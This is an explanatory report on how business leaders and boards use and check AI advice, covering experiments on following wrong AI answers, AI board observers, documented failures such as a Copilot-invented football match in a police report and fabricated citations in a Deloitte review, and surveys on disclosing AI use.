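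In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without telling participants, Shaw and Nave set the assistant to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People who consulted it about a puzzle followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, the figure for wrong answers was 73.2%, though press accounts often report the first experiment's 80% for the whole group.

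People opened the assistant on only about 53% of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time, so they followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was available and wrong.

Many people who followed a faulty assistant would have given the same answer unaided, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and people whose assistant was wrong got 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. If an unopened assistant has no effect, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of cases in which people opened it, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. About 80 of every 100 people who consulted a faulty assistant followed it. By this estimate, roughly 53 of those 80 would have been wrong anyway, and the other 27 were most clearly misled by the assistant.

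People with a correct assistant got 71.0% of the puzzles right, a gain of 25.2 points. Access to the AI would therefore raise average accuracy on these puzzles as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ 39.5). Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) similarly argues that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate. But the average is a poor guide to a single €60 million decision, because a company can't offset one ruinous error with several small improvements.

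Participants differed a lot in how often they followed wrong AI answers. Shaw and Nave's results imply that if a typical person would follow a wrong answer 80% of the time, someone whose trust in AI is one standard deviation higher would follow it about 93% of the time. Someone who scores one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test would follow it only about 48% of the time. Executives might do well on the reasoning test, but in Charter's survey they trusted AI more than their staff did, so it is hard to say how often they would follow wrong answers.

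*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a smaller study in which researchers inserted plausible false information into an AI model's answers and logged 77 people using it for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. The people who overrelied on the model skipped the step of understanding the task, copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Some executives in Charter's survey similarly used AI outputs they doubted.

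### Experiments on judging business ideas

AI improved people's decisions in the experiment that comes closest to choosing between strategic options. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real applications to a health challenge. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an application, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

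Evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, across 3,002 decisions. The written rationales didn't improve the decisions further, but they made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, by 12 percentage points when it recommended rejection on subjective grounds.

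iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI's rationales substantially increased "false negatives", ideas that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. These errors are also hard to notice later, because a company may never learn that it was wrong to reject Romania, whereas it would eventually see the losses from wrongly picking Poland. MIT Solve is considering automatically rejecting the weakest applications in future rounds, while still guarding against false negatives. It isn't yet confident enough to give applicants the AI's rationales as feedback.

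Lane and colleagues found similar effects among experts and volunteers, so expertise didn't seem to help. But they counted MIT Solve's employees, reviewers and financial sponsors as experts, so a sponsor with no medical background could qualify. The result is therefore weak evidence about leaders with long experience in their field, such as a chief executive who has spent thirty years in heating equipment.

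In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared AI evaluations of business models directly with those of human experts, with no human reviewing the AI's output. The AI models ranked 60 AI-written business models in one study and 60 from a competition in another. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined evaluations from several AI models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble those of the experts.

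That gives the Danish company a reason to distrust a single AI answer on Poland versus Romania, and perhaps to ask for many answers and combine them. However, agreement with experts doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because experts also misjudge new businesses. The combined ranking may be most useful for finding an option that the executives dismissed too early.

AI can also replace some of what colleagues contribute. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems for the company, alone or in teams, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. The experiment measured the quality of their work, not their ability to spot AI errors. A company that responds by assigning one person instead of two loses someone who might have objected.

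### Why people miss the errors

The usual explanations for missed AI errors are that people anchor on a fluent answer, gain confidence from detail, stop paying attention when errors are rare and lack time to think. The experiments isolate only some of these causes.

The evidence is strongest for fluent detail, because Lane and colleagues gave some evaluators the AI's recommendation with a rationale and others the recommendation alone. Those who saw the rationale followed the AI more often on subjective criteria, and the rationale must have caused the difference. It is less clear whether the detail also made people more confident. Shaw and Nave measured confidence, but they varied whether people had an AI assistant, not how much detail it gave. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, though about half of the assistant's answers were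 wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. The executives in the Nvidia experiment wrote down their own forecasts before consulting ChatGPT, but using it still made their forecasts worse, so an AI answer can do harm even when it doesn't come first. To isolate anchoring, researchers would need to show the AI's forecast to some people before they form a view and to others afterwards.

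The idea that people grow careless when errors are rare predates most of these experiments. The D^3 Institute at Harvard presents Dell'Acqua's 2022 study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, as an example of how impressive AI performance can hide over-reliance. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes more recent work by Bastani and Cachon on the economics of the problem. As AI gets more reliable, a company has to pay people more to keep checking it properly, because nearly all the output they check is already correct. The company may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

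If 10 claims in 100 are wrong, a checker who spends ten minutes tracing each claim finds an error about every 100 minutes. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes almost 17 hours on average, or about two working days. Shaw and Nave's experiments can't test whether people miss more errors when errors are rare, because the assistant they used was wrong about half the time. Their participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using a good model today, so the experiments may understate how often people miss a rare error.

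Time pressure clearly made people less accurate, but the evidence that it made them more likely to defer to AI is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Accuracy without AI was 32.6% for those with the limit and 46.9% for those with no limit. People who consulted a faulty AI assistant followed it at almost the same rate in both groups, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without. In a combined analysis of all three experiments, however, the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people followed the AI's wrong answers. The plausible range was 1.03 to 9.88 times, so the effect could be very small or very large.

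### Which remedies worked

Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right had the largest measured effect on rejecting bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some received this feedback and earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither the payments nor the feedback. They also followed correct AI answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all AI answers.

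That still left them accepting more than half of the wrong answers. Their accuracy shows another limit of the remedy:

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Without rewards and feedback, people scored 11.7 points lower with a faulty AI assistant than when working alone, and with rewards and feedback they scored 18.7 points lower. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm. People became better at the puzzles in general, so there were more puzzles they could have solved alone but might get wrong with the faulty assistant.

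The table also suggests why AI may help experienced people less. People who are better at a task alone need a more accurate AI to improve their results. For the group with rewards and feedback, the assistant would have to be right about 53% of the time to raise average accuracy, compared with 31% for the other group.

Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Feedback is harder to arrange for strategic decisions, because it takes years to learn whether, say, a plant in Poland has succeeded. But a company can tell reviewers the same day whether a figure they approved matches its source. It could also put a few false figures into a practice paper and show reviewers which ones they missed.

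AI explanations have helped on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw AI explanations did best, agreeing with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and answering correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. If that held for the questions these people saw, they got about 72.5% right (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%), more than they would have by always following the AI or by ignoring it at random.

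The contrast with the MIT Solve experiment probably comes from the tasks. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, so the reader can spot a bad argument, whereas a rationale for rejecting a health venture may rest on a judgment about originality, which the reader can't look up. Explanations in a board paper are therefore likely to be more useful when they point to a calculation or a passage in a source than when they describe a market as "attractive".

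Peer discussion improved the Nvidia forecasts, but the ChatGPT users had no chance to try it. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with human dialogue, but their experiment didn't test that combination. It also didn't test whether forming a view first helps, because every participant did so. The ChatGPT users' forecasts got worse anyway, though they might have been even worse without that step.

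General warnings seem to achieve little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial which concluded that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Such a warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the reader decide which figures to check first. The persuasion study led to more specific advice, such as checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI critique the output, but Walsh presents this as a recommendation, not a tested remedy.

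In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators who clicked more while considering the AI's factual reasons for rejection overrode those rejections more often. Lane and colleagues see this as early evidence of closer scrutiny. But people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more for that reason, so the result doesn't prove that making people click more would help.

### Would a real board do better?

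Real acquisition decisions involve staff, weeks of preparation and a great deal of money at risk, unlike a test that people take alone in a few minutes for 20 cents. These differences might help people catch more errors in real decisions.

More time probably helps, but only if people use it to check the AI's answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with no time limit still followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they got from the AI. They could have worked through the puzzle on paper but mostly didn't. A board with three weeks to review an analysis can also choose whether to check it, but its directors have several hundred other pages to read.

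Rewards as small as 20 cents, combined with feedback, doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, but that result is a poor guide to a €60 million decision. The company bears most of that loss, and the executive who sponsored the project may gain more from approval than from finding a reason to stop. None of these experiments gave participants a career interest in the AI being right.

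The objection about staff is the strongest. Suppose an analyst, an executive and a board separately review the same claims, and each rejects 20% of the wrong ones, as Shaw and Nave's participants did without rewards. About 51% of wrong claims would survive all three reviews (0.8³). If each rejects 42%, only about 20% would survive. Three reviews would therefore catch many more errors than one person working alone, and laboratory studies of individuals don't measure this improvement.

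But the calculation holds only if each reviewer checks the claim independently. If the executive and the board rely on the analyst's check, 80% of the wrong claims go undetected.

These experiments also used old models. Kellogg's and Lane's teams used GPT-4, and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, both several generations behind OpenAI's current models. Today's models make fewer mistakes on this kind of task, so an executive who follows them will be right more often than the participants were. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often leaders end up with a wrong answer, but a better guide to what leaders might do when they get one, especially if it comes with a good explanation.

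## What do documented cases show about checking in practice?

In two well-documented failures, several people missed AI errors they could have caught with documents they already had. Outsiders found the errors weeks later. In another failure, a corporate dispute that a court decided in 2026, the chief executive received sound advice but acted against it. Success stories are much less detailed, and most come from the organisations that run the AI or the companies that sell it.

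### AI systems with a permanent seat

A few investment firms have given an AI system a standing role in their decisions. General Atlantic's investment committee, for example, includes a non-voting AI called Ada. According to Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025), chief executive Bill Ford compared Ada to a private large language model built on the firm's history.

In February 2024, International Holding Company, the largest listed firm in the United Arab Emirates, made an AI called Aiden Insight a board observer (Fortune, 2024). Aletihad reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, introduced an AI board observer called Ain around the time its board approved the 2024 accounts.

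| System | What it receives | What it produces | Limit on its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, General Atlantic | 45 years of investment memos, deals, their results and financial models | A view on proposed deals | No vote |
| Aiden Insight, IHC | Business and financial data, market trends, economic indicators | Analysis, risk assessments, a dashboard | Observer, no vote |
| Ain, MGX | Data from MGX's own systems and outside sources | Information for the board and investment committee, by voice if they wish | Observer |

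In public, the firms mostly describe what the systems can do and give little indication of who checks the output. In a press release, IHC (2024) credited Aiden with enabling the board to make well-informed decisions at its first meeting, on 6 May 2024. IHC published the release the next day, too early to know how good those decisions were.

A later IHC release, carried by Zawya, describes Aiden as working with both the board and the top executives and carrying out "strategic tasks" for them. The phrase could cover anything from drawing a chart to screening an acquisition. Working for both groups could also weaken the board's scrutiny, because directors might use Aiden to check a proposal that executives had prepared with its help.

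IHC originally named the Emirati AI company G42, working with Microsoft, as Aiden's developer, but the later release credits the development entirely to a firm called aleria. A director who trusts Aiden because of its early record would need to know how much of the original system remains.

Aiden, an AI in the boardroom of Abu Dhabi's IHC, is a non-voting observer, according to Fast Company Middle East's *An AI-powered observer takes a seat at Abu Dhabi’s IHC’s boardroom*. Kole (2024), however, called it an AI board member in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* and compared it with Vital, an AI that a Hong Kong investment firm had put on its board ten years earlier. Denying an AI a vote keeps the formal decision with people, but its errors can still influence how they vote. For example, five directors might all rely on a wrong profit margin that the AI gave them.

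Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its AI board member, SKAI, a vote in 2025. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), the fund's chief executive said SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, and SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

### What 80–90% agreement means

Capgemini Research Institute reports that Ada agrees with the people it works with 80–90% of the time. A tool can reach that level without any insight, so the figure alone does not show that Ada's analysis is sound.

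If the committee rejects 180 of 200 deals, a tool that rejects every deal would match the committee's decisions 90% of the time. A tool that approves a random 10% of deals would match them about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both rates are within the range reported for Ada.

General Atlantic's committee may reject a much smaller share, because staff probably drop most weak ideas before the committee sees them. If the committee approved half the deals, a tool that rejected every deal would match its decisions only 50% of the time, and 85% agreement would show that Ada predicts the committee well.

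Ada might be bad at picking investments even if it usually agrees with the committee. Suppose the committee is right about 70% of deals and Ada agrees with it on 85%. Ada could then be right on anywhere from 55% of deals, if the committee was right in every disagreement, to 85%, if the committee was wrong in every one.

Some of the agreement may also be imitation, since Ada learned from the firm's memos. But it learned from the outcomes of past deals too, which might help it correct the firm's habits.

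The disagreements are more informative. With 200 deals and 85% agreement, there would be 30. Perhaps Ada opposed 10 deals that the committee approved and favoured 20 that it rejected. The firm would eventually learn how the 10 performed, but it might never learn how most of the 20 did. For a fair comparison, it would have to record Ada's view and each member's before anyone saw the others. Ford told Axios that Ada had disagreed with the human voters before, so the firm has at least some cases to study.

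### How individual leaders use AI

Birchall reported in November 2026 that boards were using AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. In a survey by Board Intelligence, which builds AI software for boards, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 share index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before important meetings and reduce human bias.

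At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. The chief executive of another company has it play an activist investor. Both examples come from Birchall's article, which also quotes the head of Diligent, a boardroom software company, as saying that AI spares boards "awkward" arguments.

Asking an AI for objections is a sensible way to counter flattery, but an AI told to oppose every deal will also oppose good ones, so someone needs to check its objections. For example, if it warned the Danish heat pump maker about a rival's half-built plant in Poland, an analyst could find out whether the plant exists.

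Marc Benioff's practice of having AI grade Salesforce's draft strategy needs similar care. Nobody can trace a grade of B+ to a source, but someone can look up a competitor's expansion plans if the AI gives them as the reason for the grade. Benioff's account also comes from a chief executive whose company sells AI to businesses.

Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ says some boards have used AI to break a stalemate. This is probably the riskiest use in Birchall's article. When directors are evenly split, an AI can determine the outcome even without a vote, and the directors have already failed to settle the question from the evidence they have. It would be safer to check the claim they disagree about or postpone the decision.

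### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety group that advises Birmingham's city council decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police. This was a public safety decision rather than a business investment, but official documents trace the errors in unusual detail.

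Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, produced the most famous error, a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a report by the then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found the match in a written police report for a meeting on 24 October. The group had decided on the ban eight days earlier, so the invented match did not lead to it.

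Other AI-generated material had reached the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, describes how the group's chair asked the police on 9 October for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, the officer in overall charge of the operation, replied the next day with claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, some of which came from an AI search.

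The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, when the group decided on the ban. But Cooke notes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

After public criticism of the ban, the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for "robust" information, and Cooke found eight inaccurate statements in the report they supplied. The force wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, although its own records showed about 2,000 and the Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. The force also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into the river, but according to the Dutch police, the person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter.

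Official Dutch reports confirmed the Dutch police's account of that incident, and West Midlands Police had already assessed those reports. Opening them again would have exposed the error. At least seven people or groups had a chance to catch one or more of the mistakes:

| Who | What they could have checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member who researched the match | Copilot's claims against a fixture list | Allegedly did nothing to keep false information out of briefings |
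| Gold commander | The letter of 10 October against the Dutch reports | Sent it with inaccurate claims |
| Silver commander, who planned the operation | The report of 24 October against the same sources | Repeated earlier errors and added new ones |
| Officer in charge of intelligence | The material in that report | Had no part in preparing it |
| Chief constable | Where the match came from, once MPs asked | Gave MPs two wrong explanations |
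| Safety group | Public records of events in Amsterdam | Asked for more justification but accepted the recommendation |
| Police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force | The police account against a Dutch report he quoted to MPs | Said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence |

Journalists exposed the problem. In November, The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about claims in the leaked report, and the police did not recognise some of them. On 1 December, MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026, he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the reference to the match came from a Google search.

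Someone else at the force told Cooke's inspectors that it was a Copilot hallucination. Guildford corrected his evidence on 12 January, 80 days after the false report went to the meeting. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not looking into the evidence himself.

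According to The New Arab's *UK*, the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he announced his retirement. In August, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), notified Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, that it was investigating them for possible gross misconduct. It is investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. These notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC also says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, but this can only be true of the decision to keep the ban in place.

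AI was only part of the problem. Cooke and the MPs both concluded that confirmation bias affected the force's assessment, and Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The police also had genuine intelligence about protests and threats against Maccabi fans. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's chair told Parliament that the force had not cross-checked its information, whether it came from AI or elsewhere, and had not authorised the use of AI at that stage. Copilot's output still ended up in the report, and a source check could have kept it out.

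### References added at the end

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and an article that did not exist. Correspondence released by that department and the Department of Finance shows how this happened.

The client had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. But the errors came from a separate use of AI, after the review was finished. Deloitte's team gave AI tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case.

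The citation job probably looked like clerical work. The team could have caught invented titles with an equally clerical check, by comparing the list of sources it gave the AI with the list it got back and investigating any work that appeared only on the second. Deloitte told the government that its staff had training in reviewing AI output against source materials. They reviewed this output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

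The person who ran the prompt had both lists. Deloitte's reviewers, whoever approved the report for release, and the client could then have looked up the references in a library catalogue before the client published the report. This didn't require an understanding of welfare law.

Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* credits an outsider, University of Sydney academic Christopher Rudge, with identifying the errors in the report. A journalist contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Lisa Burton Crawford, the supposed author of two books cited in the report, had confirmed that neither existed, though Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages.

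The court case in Deloitte's document was real, and Deloitte gave its Federal Court file number, but the summary contained errors. Storyboard18 also reports that the case was fabricated, which the official letters contradict.

The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the reported A$440,000 price. Deloitte said it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department disputed this. According to Region, a version of the report with more than a dozen errors removed appeared on the department's website on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country.

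A department spokesperson told Accounting Times that the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged. This may be right, since the AI completed the citations after the analysis was done, but the claim is based on a review directed by Deloitte's own chief risk officer.

The problem with one reference may have gone beyond formatting. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a principle for designing the system, but the real article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. If Carney's article doesn't support the principle, correcting the title leaves the argument just as weak and makes the weakness harder to notice, because a reader who looks up the article will now find it.

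### The chief executive who asked ChatGPT for a plan

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control of its operations and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that a new game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an extra payment of $191.8 million.

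According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned chief executive Changhan Kim on 2 June that the company would probably still owe the money after dismissing the leaders, and that it might face a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

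Kim later asked ChatGPT what to do if Krafton couldn't reach a deal with the studio. It produced a plan that included locking down the studio's publishing rights, appealing to fans and preparing legal materials. Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month and dismissed the three leaders on 1 July.

In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive. The court extended the period for earning the extra payment by 258 days, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026). The court will decide in a later phase of the case whether Krafton owes damages.

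By early June, both ChatGPT and Park, a knowledgeable colleague, had told Kim that the payment would be hard to avoid. He then asked ChatGPT a different question, which took the fight with the studio for granted, and received a detailed plan for winning it. The mistake was in his question, and no invented source misled him. An executive who asks for "the case for Poland" makes a similar mistake. The most useful check would have been to compare each step of the plan with the contract to see whether it was allowed.

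ChatGPT may not have changed the outcome. Kim already thought the contract was a bad deal, and Krafton's lawyers and strategists helped carry out the takeover. The case is better evidence that a leader can ignore good advice from any source than that AI causes bad decisions.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs. He had shared the no-deal plan with a colleague, which left another copy, but the deleted logs might have shown how he worded his questions and whether ChatGPT repeated its warning.

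### Errors and successes that stay hidden

All three cases became public because outsiders obtained documents. The Australian department published Deloitte's report, someone leaked the police report, and a lawsuit brought Krafton's internal messages into court. Outsiders rarely see a board paper on an acquisition. To use invented percentages, if 5% of papers with a serious AI error became public, and readers spotted the error in half of those, there would be 40 flawed papers for every known case. The true ratio could easily be higher for private companies.

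Successful checks are even less visible. If an analyst spots an invented football match and deletes it before sending the report, nobody has a reason to investigate, so a collection of scandals makes checking look less effective than it is. Accounts of AI in the boardroom are biased toward successes. IHC issued a press release the day after Aiden's first meeting, but a firm whose AI observer had misled its directors would have good reason to keep quiet.

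## Do leaders disclose that AI contributed to a decision?

Most senior leaders don't publicly disclose that AI contributed to a decision, and many don't disclose it inside the company either. Capgemini Research Institute asked 500 top executives how open they were about AI's part in business decisions, and only 11% said they publicly highlighted it or planned to. The others have some reason to keep quiet, because experiments show that people who disclose using AI are trusted less. But a board that doesn't know AI was used is likely to look for the wrong errors.

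### What each audience could check

Disclosure helps verification only if the people who hear about the AI can do something with the information. In the Danish company's case, they could do the following:

| Audience | What they could do if they knew AI had drafted the paper on Poland | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Read the prompt, open the folder and see whether the model had read the distributors' interviews | Very little, if the analyst kept the files |
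| The board | Ask which claims someone had traced, or order a second analysis from a team using a different model | The files, unless directors ask for them |
| Investors and clients | Compare published figures with the accounts, or look up the references in a report they paid for | Internal data and drafts |
| The public | Compare published claims with public records | Nearly everything else |

The company has good reason not to tell the public about a Polish plant before the vote, since a rival could act on the news, but that reason doesn't apply to its own directors. How many executives tell colleagues and the board about AI's role therefore matters more for verification than how many tell the public (11%).

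### Who stays silent

Taken in the order of the four answers on Capgemini's chart, the results are:

| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| We publicly highlight AI's use in business decisions, or plan to | 11% |
| We are open about it internally but not externally | 37% |
| We do not actively communicate AI's role internally or externally | 52% |
| We strongly discourage or avoid publicly associating decisions with AI | 1% |

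The 52% would include an executive who never raises the subject but would answer truthfully if a director asked. A subheading in Computing's *AI adoption accelerates despite fears of an AI winter, says research*, which says that "few will admit it", therefore overstates these results. Companies don't announce which spreadsheet software they use either, and that isn't usually considered concealment.

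Some of the silent executives may also have had nothing to disclose, because only 59% of the sample used AI actively or selectively in strategic decisions. The share of all executives who used it and stayed silent could be from 11% to 52%.

Among those who preferred not to talk about AI publicly, 72% cited the risk to their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong, and 57% worried about how clients, partners and the public see AI. In a separate question, 69% of executives said the difficulty of explaining AI-influenced decisions was a top concern. An executive who can't explain how AI produced a forecast can avoid being asked by not mentioning the AI.

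### Where the 54% comes from

Capgemini also cites a study by SAP in which 54% of C-suite leaders admitted to hiding their AI habits. Its footnote leads to a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2025), *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, which gives the figure as 53.4% and the source as WalkMe, a software company that SAP owns. WalkMe (2025) surveyed 1,000 American workers of all ranks who used AI in their jobs, in July 2025. This survey is easily confused with the one in SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), which asked 300 top executives at large American companies how far they trusted AI.

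WalkMe's announcement has no separate figure for the C-suite. It does have one for all workers, but the description of what those workers admitted to has changed from one publication to the next. SAP (2025) reworded it in its own summary, and WalkMe did so a year later in *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026):

| Source | What workers admitted to | All workers, 2025 | C-suite, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkMe, August 2025 | Claiming not to use AI, to avoid judgment | 49% | – |
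| SAP, August 2025 | Hiding their use of AI, to avoid judgment | 49% | – |
| Lichtenberg, August 2025 | Hiding their use of AI at work, to avoid judgment | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Capgemini Research Institute, 2026 | Concealing their AI habits | – | 54% |
| WalkMe, August 2026 | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 48.7% | – |

The figures for all workers, like those for Gen Z, are so close that they probably come from a single question. For Gen Z, WalkMe wrote that 62% had hidden their AI use, while Lichtenberg wrote that 62.6% had done work with AI and pretended it was all their own.

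The wording matters because a chief executive who uses AI and claims not to is lying, whereas one can pass off an AI-written speech as their own just by delivering it. One such speech might be enough for them to answer yes. None of these versions refers to strategic decisions.

The C-suite figure is also imprecise. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were C-level executives, its margin of error would be about 10 points, so the 4.6-point difference between them and all workers could easily be due to chance. That is weak evidence for the claim in Lichtenberg's headline that C-suite leaders are the "most worried about getting caught".

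The figure is probably out of date as well. In June 2026, only 32.5% of 2,037 workers told WalkMe that they had passed off AI-generated work as their own. If executives' answers fell in the same proportion, about 36% would now say they had done so. WalkMe thinks workers have become more comfortable with AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, suggests that many now sincerely believe in their AI skills and no longer need to fake them.

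### What disclosure costs the discloser

Executives who expect disclosing AI use to hurt them are probably right. Across 13 experiments, *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) consistently found that people and organisations that disclosed AI use, including supervisors, analysts and investment funds, were trusted less than those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

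Trust fell even when the discloser said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use. This weakens the case for silence among the 72% who fear for their reputation, because a failed decision may lead to an investigation that uncovers the AI anyway. But an executive who cares only about being trusted may still do better by staying silent. Silence loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below the trust lost through disclosure divided by the trust lost through exposure. If disclosure would lose 20% of a board's trust and exposure 40%, that threshold is 50%, and the actual chance may be lower because outsiders rarely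 see board papers. The company has a different interest, because it loses money if the paper is wrong.

A later experiment tested disclosure by a company's boss. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter from its managing director dismissing a colleague. One version included a notice that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the other had only a loading symbol in place of the notice. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the notice and 2.81 without it. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, which means that about 63% of the time, a randomly chosen person who hadn't seen the notice would trust the director more than a randomly chosen person who had.

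The study had so few participants that the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the one measured, but the same researchers found the same pattern in a replication. People who saw the notice also considered the director's methods less typical and the director less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal, because people will no longer find it odd.

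People expect a human to take trouble over a dismissal letter because it is personal, so the penalty might be smaller for a market forecast. Participants also judged a stranger, while directors may have known their chief executive for years. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results may not apply to established relationships.

Results from other research are more mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar penalties for disclosing AI use in news, but also an advertising experiment in which disclosure helped in some cases and hurt in others. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which disclosure didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, though they thought its creator was less qualified. A board might likewise accept the paper on Poland but think less of the analyst.

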